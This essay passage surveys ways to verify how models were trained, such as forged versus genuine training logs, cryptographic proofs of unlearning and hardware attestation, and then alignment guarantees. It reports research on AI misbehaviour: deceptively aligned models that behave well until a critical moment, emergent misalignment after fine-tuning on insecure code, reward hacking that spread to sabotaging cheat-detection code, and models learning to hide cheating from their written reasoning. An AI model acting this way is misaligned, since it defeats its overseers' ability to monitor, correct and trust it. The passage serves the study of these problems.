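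When the forger had to replace every record in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit arithmetic and in one of two 16-bit formats. In the other 16-bit format, which is coarser, they were about 100 times as large. A verifier who had measured the honest variation would notice either difference.

Replacing one record in a large batch was sometimes much easier. The errors ranged from about ten times the honest variation to nearly 100,000 times, though in the coarse 16-bit format some were no larger than the honest variation. The difficulty depended on how well the model already fitted the deleted record. A record with a small loss usually has a small gradient, so replacing it with another such record barely changes the batch average. Early in training, losses are large and good substitutes are rare. Since a record normally appears once in every pass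 through the data, the forger also has to succeed at these hard early steps.

The verifier still has to choose the tolerance, and if it is too strict, the verifier may reject an honest clinic's log. Suppose the verifier measures a variation of 10⁻⁸ on its own processor and uses that as the limit. An honest log from a different processor can be off by as much as 10⁻⁶, so the verifier would reject it. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues would accept no error, arguing that the original hardware, software and random seeds reproduce every step exactly. Suliman and colleagues got zero error this way after turning off an optimisation that changes the order of additions, but a verifier often doesn't have the original hardware.

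A forger could pass even a check with zero tolerance by finding different records with exactly the same gradient. The substitute x = 1, y = 3 worked because the model had only one parameter. If the model predicts θx + c, with c = 0, the gradients for θ and c are −4 and −2 for the original record but −4 and −4 for the substitute. Suliman and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected classifiers trained on one record at a time, no two different records have the same gradient. With larger batches, infinitely many different batches can share a gradient, but they may contain impossible data, such as an image with fractional pixel values. The researchers know of no efficient way to find valid batches and conjecture that the search may be infeasible.

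Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how common suitable substitutes are. They consider all records whose gradient is within ε of the deleted record's gradient, and bound the volume of this set. Under mild assumptions, the volume shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d−r)/2)

where d is the number of features in a record and r is roughly the number of directions in which a record can change without much effect on the gradient. For linear regression r is 2. With ten features, a tolerance ten times smaller therefore reduces the bound by a factor of 10,000. Dixit and colleagues extend the result to batches.

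This result and the theorem that forgeable logs exist for every tolerance can both be true, because Thudi and colleagues fix the tolerance and let the batches grow, whereas Dixit and colleagues fix the batch size and let the tolerance shrink.

When the volume is small, a random draw will almost never produce a substitute, but a forger can search for one instead. Dixit and colleagues answer that the forger would then have to use atypical records, which statistical tests could detect. This answer is weaker when a dataset contains near-duplicates, because a near-duplicate of the deleted record is typical and has almost the same gradient.

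### What remains of the argument

If forging is as hard as these results suggest, a complete log that passes a strict check is good evidence of which records produced the model. Logs are then more informative in practice than Thudi and colleagues concluded, at least when the verifier can repeat every step and measure how much the results vary without forgery.

Their point about models doesn't depend on forging. The threshold learner returns 0.52 for infinitely many datasets, and nobody has to search for them. The difficulty of forging a log therefore doesn't help a patient who sees only the finished model. The first definition of unlearning also remains inadequate, because whether the clinic has complied depends on what it did with its actual data, not on whether some other suitable dataset exists.

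### Cryptographic proofs of training

A verifier can avoid both the tolerance and the repeated training if the clinic supplies a cryptographic proof. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) presents such a system. The clinic publishes short fingerprints of its dataset and its model, and computes a proof that the agreed program produced the model from the dataset. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, proving a false claim would take an infeasible amount of computation. The program uses fixed-precision numbers and always performs the same operations, so the result has to match exactly.

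When a patient requests deletion, the clinic proves three things:

1. It ran the agreed unlearning procedure on the old model.
2. It added the fingerprint of her record to a list from which nothing can be removed.
3. No record on that list is in the current training set.

Every later proof of training includes the third check, so the clinic can't put the record back without being detected. The clinic could still enter the same data under an invented patient's name. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave that problem open, because two real patients may have identical data.

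The proofs were expensive even for tiny models. These are the times for three passes through 100 records with ten features each:

| Model | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Network with 2 hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Network with 4 hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

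Later systems handle far larger networks. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported a proof for an image network with 10 million parameters. Generating the proof took about 15 minutes per training step with batches of 16 images. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. VaultGemma was trained for that many steps, with a hundred times as many parameters and far larger batches.

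A valid proof of training doesn't by itself rule out forging. Thudi and colleagues noted that a trainer can run a genuine computation on substitute records. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that a dishonest trainer can deliberately choose the batches that SGD is supposed to pick at random. In their system, a verifiable random function picks the batches. Its output looks random, but anyone can check that the trainer computed it correctly and didn't choose it. If the function's inputs are fixed in advance, this should also stop a clinic from training with 20 seeds and submitting the proof for the model it likes best.

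Random batches don't help if the training set contains a near-duplicate of the deleted record. Wang and colleagues therefore require a further proof that compares the updates from the remaining records with the update from the deleted one, and flags any that are too similar. A flag is only a reason to look more closely, because a similar record may belong to someone else. If two patients both have a level of 0.35 and one asks for deletion, the clinic is still allowed to use the other's record.

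### Records kept by the hardware

The chips used for training could also record what they did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor. This guarantee processor would monitor all data and instructions going into and out of the chip, and sign claims about them with a secret key that would be erased if the enclosure were opened. Processors in many enclosures could combine their records into one statement, such as that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computation, without revealing the details.

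For a deletion request, the relevant statement would be that no batch contained a record with a given fingerprint. The verifier wouldn't need to repeat the training, and the clinic wouldn't need to produce a proof of every step, which takes a lot of computation. But both would have to trust the enclosure, the processor's software and the factory that made the hardware.

The system that Petrie and colleagues describe is still a design. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and can verify some facts about the computation. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, confidential computing on graphics processors didn't yet support work spread over several processors, such as the training of large models.

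### A correct run of a poor procedure

All these methods provide evidence that a particular procedure ran, but not that the procedure is any good. Eisenhofer and colleagues' system accepts any unlearning procedure that the parties have agreed on, including approximate ones. A clinic could use the system to prove that it had correctly applied amnesiac unlearning and changed θ from 1.32 to 0.92. The proof would be valid even though retraining would have given a θ of 1.

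A worse procedure may even take less time to prove. When Eisenhofer and colleagues deleted 10 of the linear regression's 100 records, the proof of retraining took 4 minutes and 58 seconds, and the proof of amnesiac unlearning took 2 minutes and 18 seconds. A third method, which adjusts the parameters to increase the loss on the deleted records, took only 53 seconds to prove. A procedure that returned the old model unchanged would take even less time, and its proof would be just as valid if the parties had agreed on that procedure.

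To know that an approximate procedure removes enough, the patient needs both the proof that it ran and a theorem about it, such as a bound on how far deleting any one record can move the parameters.

Even a proof of exact retraining does not show that the clinic's dataset was correct. After the clerk mislabelled the point 0.90, the clinic could prove cryptographically that the right program had produced the cut-off of 0.90 from its records, but the model would still diagnose the disease in healthy patients.

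## Guarantees about training in AI alignment

The clerk's mistake is easy to recognise because everyone agrees on what the right model would do. AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, has no such agreed standard. The requirement can still take the usual form, that A(D; r) satisfies φ in at least 1 − δ of runs, but nobody has an exact φ that defines "has the intended aims". Good training results can't replace this definition. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions can match the training data and still differ elsewhere, which is the problem of underspecification again.

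### Regret bounds as safety requirements

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, starts from exact requirements and looks for algorithms that provably meet them. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she writes that the aim is to prove that methods of aligning AI work under clearly stated assumptions. Her requirements are mainly regret bounds, which limit how far an agent's total reward can fall short of a benchmark, such as the reward of the best policy. A regret bound becomes a safety guarantee if only safe behaviour can earn a nearly optimal reward.

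Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, contrasts this with the more common approach of starting from known algorithms, such as neural networks, and asking how they might go wrong. He doesn't think the order matters much in itself, since any property proved about a known algorithm can later be used as a requirement. He disagrees with Kosoy about what the proofs would have to contain.

Standard regret bounds don't fit an agent in the real world, because they usually assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons. In one possible world, button A leads to a reward of −1 in every later round and button B to +1. In another, the rewards are swapped, and the agent can't tell which world it is in. If it presses A with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is 2pT in the first world and 2(1 − p)T in the second. At least one of these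 is T or more, so no algorithm has low regret in both worlds. A trap is a state, like the one the wrong button leads to, after which regret must grow in proportion to time.

Kosoy's remedy is to let the agent hand decisions to a human. She assumes that the human never enters a trap and takes the best action at least some of the time. The agent learns from the human's choices which actions are safe, and hands over fewer decisions as it learns. Under these assumptions, she proved a regret bound for environments that can contain traps and are never restarted.

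A later proposal also allows for human error. It requires that the agent not make disaster more likely than if the human worked alone. Suppose the human correctly estimates a 1% risk of disaster in the next hour. The agent draws five courses of action from its model of what the human might do, and takes the one it expects to turn out best. Even if it misjudges them completely, the risk is at most 5%, because a disaster would require at least one of the five to be disastrous. The agent takes over only if it can show that the expected benefit outweighs the extra risk. The argument holds only if the human estimates risks accurately and the agent's model of the human is close to the truth.

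Both guarantees cover only the agent's intended outputs, such as text on a screen, so they don't apply if the agent exploits a bug in its computer to send messages over the internet. Kosoy suggests that developers could in principle guard against this by running the agent under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them, but this is far too slow for practical use.

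### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Most regret bounds also assume realizability, meaning that the true world is one of the agent's hypotheses. The threshold learner assumes this in a small way, by assuming that a true cut-off exists. Realizability is much less plausible for an agent in the physical world, which is far more complex than anything the agent can compute. It is even harder to satisfy when the world contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation ever finishes.

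A weaker assumption is enough for Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Their hypotheses can leave part of the world open. For each action a, a hypothesis M gives a set M(a) of probability distributions over outcomes, and the environment may pick a different one from the set in every round, even in response to what the agent did earlier. The guaranteed value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set:

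f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[reward]

Regret over T rounds is then

T · max f(a) − expected total reward

in the worst environment that M allows.

For example, a robot can carry trays through either of two corridors. Its probability of success is between 60% and 95% in the wide corridor, depending on how people behave, and between 70% and 75% in the narrow one. The guaranteed probabilities are 60% and 70%, so the benchmark for 1,000 trips is 700 successes. A robot that always takes the narrow corridor has no regret, even if people in the wide one always step aside and it could have succeeded 950 times there. But if the hypothesis class also contains the true hypothesis that the wide corridor works at least 90% of the time, the robot must learn to use the wide corridor to have low regret relative to that hypothesis.

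Appel and Kosoy chose this modest benchmark because in some environments of this kind, regret relative to the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. In a world with S states and A actions, they bound the regret over T episodes of H steps by about H√(S³AT), compared with an earlier bound of about H²(SAT²)^(1/3). With 10 states, 5 actions and a million episodes of 10 steps, the new bound is about a fifth of the old one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could also limit regret growth to √T.

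A simpler problem without rewards or probabilities is the subject of Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, which was on the *Conference Program* of COLT, a conference on learning theory, in June 2026. The learner may predict several labels at once. If h*(x) is the set of labels that the true rule allows for x, the prediction α is correct for the observed label y when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

Suppose patients with levels up to 0.50 always have the disease, those above 0.70 never do, and those in between may or may not. For a patient at 0.60, the prediction "positive" is a mistake if she turns out to be healthy, and "either" is correct. For a patient at 0.30, "either" is a mistake although it includes the right diagnosis, because the true rule allows only "positive" at that level.

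Kosoy proves that for every hypothesis class with finitely many labels, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds is bounded by a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to N. Ambiguous hypotheses, which allow several labels, can lead to many more mistakes than ordinary ones, which allow only one. With 101 ordinary hypotheses, a learner can always keep to at most 6 mistakes, but for some classes of 101 ambiguous hypotheses, every learner makes 100 in the worst case. The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that some hypothesis in the class is true, but a hypothesis that allows several labels is more likely to be true than one that allows a single label.

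None of these results applies to a large neural network. One of UK AISI's listed open problems is therefore to find guarantees about agents that can run on the largest existing computers, rather than idealised agents that nobody could build. Kosoy is working on a theory of how learners exploit the fact that complex things are made of simpler parts. She thinks this theory may explain why deep learning works or lead to a competing method.

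### Does a regret bound settle what the agent wants?

If someone proves that an agent earns nearly the highest possible reward, and that seizing control of its off-switch would cost it a lot of reward, then it follows that the agent leaves the switch alone. Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy, because the proof makes no reference to the agent's goals.

Byrnes expects that an AI able to invent new concepts will have to steer its own thinking towards useful ideas, much as a player steers towards winning a game. Such an AI could come to pursue goals other than the reward. Its regret could then be high, so a proof of a low regret bound would have to show that training prevents such failures, which Kosoy's proofs leave out. Byrnes accepts that algorithms that only adjust the weights of a list of hypotheses may not have this problem, but he doubts that they can reach human ability.

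Kosoy replies that the average regret of any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must tend to zero, relative to some natural prior (an initial weighting of hypotheses). She believes this is true of deep learning, and that researchers just don't yet know how to describe the prior or how fast the regret falls. But a safety argument needs both descriptions. An agent's average regret can tend to zero even if it makes a thousand serious mistakes first.

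### Testing the procedure in simulated worlds

If nobody can prove such a bound, developers might test the training procedure instead. This is the proposal of Kalai (2025), in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, a short talk by a safety researcher at OpenAI. An alignment process, in his sense, is the code that people write to produce a trained and aligned model. The test has three steps:

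1. Build many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people.
2. In each world, run the process from the beginning and put the resulting model to use there.
3. Let a small program decide whether the outcome counts as a failure, for example because the AI took control or somebody used it to kill everyone.

A simulation can run until long-term consequences appear, whereas waiting for them in reality would be too dangerous. The third step also gives an exact meaning to a principle such as "don't kill everyone", at least within the simulation.

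Kalai states the guarantee only in words, saying that a process that does not fail in worlds drawn from some distribution is unlikely to fail in further worlds from the same distribution. As with repeated training runs, 59 successes in 59 independent worlds give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 successes in 2,995 worlds. Each world requires a complete training run, and Kalai acknowledges that the method would have to require far fewer resources.

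The guarantee extends to reality only if the real world is a plausible draw from the distribution of simulated worlds. Suppose that the AI can copy itself to other computers in 1% of the simulated worlds, and that the process fails in exactly those worlds. The process then has a 55% chance of passing in all 59 worlds. If copying is possible in reality, the process will fail there, even though its average failure rate across the simulated worlds is only 1%.

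Kalai defends this approach by arguing that testing one fixed model in one simulation is worse, because developers learn nothing reliable if that simulation is wrong. A wide range of simulated worlds may expose problems that a single one would miss. He compares this to trying a medicine on many people, or even on animals, before taking it oneself. The comparison supports testing, but designers of simulations have to invent their worlds, whereas a medicine trial draws its patients from an existing population.

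### Training stories

In a 2021 essay, Evan Hubinger proposed that anyone with a plan for training a safe system should present it as a training story, which is an explicit argument rather than a theorem or a test. Its training goal describes how the finished model should work internally and why such a model would be desirable. Its training rationale explains why the procedure is expected to produce that model. The rationale covers both the constraints that the model has to satisfy, such as a low training loss, and the nudges that make training favour some of the models that satisfy them.

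In a training story for the threshold learner, the goal is a cut-off slightly below t, because it diagnoses nearly everyone correctly and no healthy patient as ill. The constraint is that the cut-off must label all five records correctly, which leaves every cut-off from 0.52 up to, but not including, 0.71. The nudge is the rule that picks the lowest of these. Both parts of the rationale, the constraint and the nudge, have proofs in this case.

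For a large neural network, the nudge is usually a conjecture, for instance that training favours simple functions and that the intended model is simpler than its rivals. *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* reproduces part of one of Hubinger's examples, in which researchers use tools for inspecting the network mainly to verify that a nudge is sufficient. The researchers halt training if the tools reveal that the model is pursuing its own goals.

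A story of this kind lets a critic dispute separately whether a model that met the training goal would be safe and whether training will produce such a model. But the format sets no standard of evidence, so a developer can tell a complete story without evidence that the decisive nudge will work. In the notation used for learners, the goal is an informal φ, and the rationale argues that φ is likely, usually without giving a value for δ.

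### A "formal solution" and the dispute over it

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger summarised his research on what happens when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Such a model is a mesa-optimiser, and inner alignment is the problem of making its objective match the one used in training. Most work on this problem has been informal or semi-formal, according to *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*.

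An exception is a theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their learner imitates a human demonstrator and never gets to restart its environment. It keeps several models of the demonstrator, weighted by how well they have predicted so far, and works as follows:

1. Take the most plausible models.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and take the action with that probability.
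3. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to act instead, and learn from the answer.

Suppose three models give the action "reply" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and the action "delete" probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The learner replies with probability 0.1, deletes with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.6. It rarely asks for help when the models give similar probabilities.

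If the learner's candidate models include the true model of the demonstrator, the learner never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Let q be the probability that the learner asks for help in a given step. Including the actions the demonstrator takes when asked, each action is at most 1 + q times as likely as if the demonstrator had acted throughout. If the values of q add up to at most 3 over the whole run, any event becomes at most e³, or about 20, times as likely. An accident that has a one in a million chance under the demonstrator therefore has at most about a 20 in a million chance under the learner. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound of this general kind and show that requests for help quickly become rare.

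*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced this result, claims that the construction limits what mesa-optimisers could accomplish. A harmful model that has predicted the demonstrator perfectly for years may plan to switch to predicting "delete" at a critical moment. When it switches, it disagrees with the true model, so the learner queries the demonstrator.

In the discussion of inner alignment, one side argued that an algorithm that comes close to the optimum in training will behave safely afterwards, because a model that optimises something other than the reward will perform worse in training. Hubinger's side replied that this fails for deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training only because it serves a different goal later. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, also argues that training may settle on a goal that is easier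 to find than the intended one, even if the model performs somewhat worse. The first side conceded that a neural network could turn out to be a deceptive model that makes one well-timed error.

A model can behave perfectly for a million training steps, and so have no training regret, then do something disastrous in its first unsupervised step. Inferring later behaviour from training therefore requires a further assumption, for example that nothing distinguishes the two situations. Cohen and colleagues' learner avoids this problem because its training never ends. It can ask for help at any time, provided that the true model stays among the plausible ones.

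That condition may be hard to meet. Considering more models makes it more likely that the true one is included, but the models then disagree more often. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought it quite possible that harmful models have at least 2¹⁰⁰ times as much prior weight as the true one. If each request for help eliminated half of the harmful weight, 100 requests would offset a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰. But if there were 2¹⁰⁰ harmful models, each set to act harmfully at a different moment, requests would never become rare in practice. Current neural networks also don't keep an explicit list of weighted models to compare.

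Others objected that an imitator cannot do much better than the person it imitates, so the theorem doesn't cover systems that developers train to surpass people. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), published in *AI Magazine*, defends the narrower claim that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and replies to six arguments to the contrary, including the one about deceptive alignment.

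### How narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) calls for a mathematical theory of how structure in the training data leads to structure inside models, and how both determine the way models generalise. Arguments for guarantees about training lack such a theory. Experiments since 2025 have shown how far training can change a model's behaviour in areas that the training data never mention.

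In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without saying so. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. They called this emergent misalignment. On eight questions they had selected, the rates were roughly as follows:

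| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Insecure code | 20% |
| The same code, requested for a computer security class | 0% |
| Insecure code only when a trigger is present, tested without the trigger | less than 0.1% |
| The same model, tested with the trigger | 50% |

The eight questions tended to bring out the effect, and on a broader set the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time. In the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported rates of up to 50% for some models.

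The third row shows that the answers in a dataset don't alone determine what a model learns, since the code was the same and only the request had changed. A rule that excluded insecure code would therefore ban harmless data too. The last two rows are relevant to the dispute about training performance, because someone who didn't know the trigger would judge the model to be almost perfectly safe.

Anthropic researchers found a similar effect in reinforcement learning later in 2025. They gave a model documents describing how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways too. In 12% of attempts at one test, it tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell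 by 75–90%. These figures come from a few models and tests, so they show that the effect exists but don't establish how often it occurs.

### Subliminal learning and a theorem about one step

In the same year, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

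The researchers named the effect subliminal learning. It also occurred when training on insecure code had made the teacher misaligned. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of questions, while students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time. The effect usually disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models.

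Their theorem helps to explain why. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters θ₀, and the teacher takes one small gradient step Δ that reduces some loss, such as a loss for not preferring owls. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs whatever. To a first approximation:

1. The teacher's outputs on those inputs have changed by JΔ, where the matrix J lists how each output depends on each parameter.
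2. With the squared loss and learning rate η, the student's step is ηJᵀJΔ.
3. The product of the two steps, Δ · ηJᵀJΔ, equals η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative.

The student's step never points away from the teacher's, so when steps are short, it can't significantly increase the loss that the teacher reduced.

For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, that both start at 0. Its liking for owls is a, and its output on number sequences is a + b. If the teacher's a rises to 0.1, so does its output on numbers. The student then trains on that output, with a learning rate of 0.5 and half the squared error as its loss. One step moves both its parameters to 0.05, giving it half the teacher's liking for owls from numbers alone. If the student had started at a = 0 and b = 0.3, the same step would have lowered its output from 0.3 to 0.1 and its a to −0.1.

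Like the guarantees for stability and privacy, this theorem is about a training procedure and holds regardless of what the network has learned. It gives no minimum size for the effect, which can be zero, and real fine-tuning takes many steps on a filtered sample of outputs. But the experiments suggest that the effect still occurs despite these differences. An auditor with a complete and genuine training log could read every record the student was trained on and find no mention of owls. To predict the result, she would also need to know which model had generated the numbers.

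### Rules for training itself

Some developers now publish rules about how they train models. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that automated graders do not receive the model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning this in its reasoning.

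The rule has an exact form. For every task x, every answer y and any two pieces of reasoning c and c′,

reward(x, c, y) = reward(x, c′, y)

One possible guarantee is that a model's reasoning affects its reward only through its answer. This is a relational property of the grader and a form of noninterference. Engineers can establish it by checking what data the grader receives, without understanding the model. They can also test it by swapping the reasoning between two transcripts with the same answer and regrading both.

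If OpenAI follows the rule, a model that writes "I will fake the test results" gets the same reward as one that fakes them silently, so training creates no direct incentive to hide the plan. The model may still have an incentive to fake the results, depending on whether the grader detects the fakes in the answer.

The rule also does not guarantee that the reasoning is honest. Rewarding an answer makes the whole transcript more likely, including the reasoning, so training still favours reasoning that tends to produce high-scoring answers. The same parameters also generate both the reasoning and the answer, so if graders teach a model to leave embarrassing facts out of its answers, it may begin to leave them out of its reasoning too. Finally, the rule applies only to automated graders in reinforcement learning, so a model could still learn misleading reasoning from examples in an earlier stage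 of training.

Outsiders can't tell from the finished model whether a developer followed the rule, because the model might write the same reasoning either way. They would need evidence about the training run, such as a log of everything the graders received.
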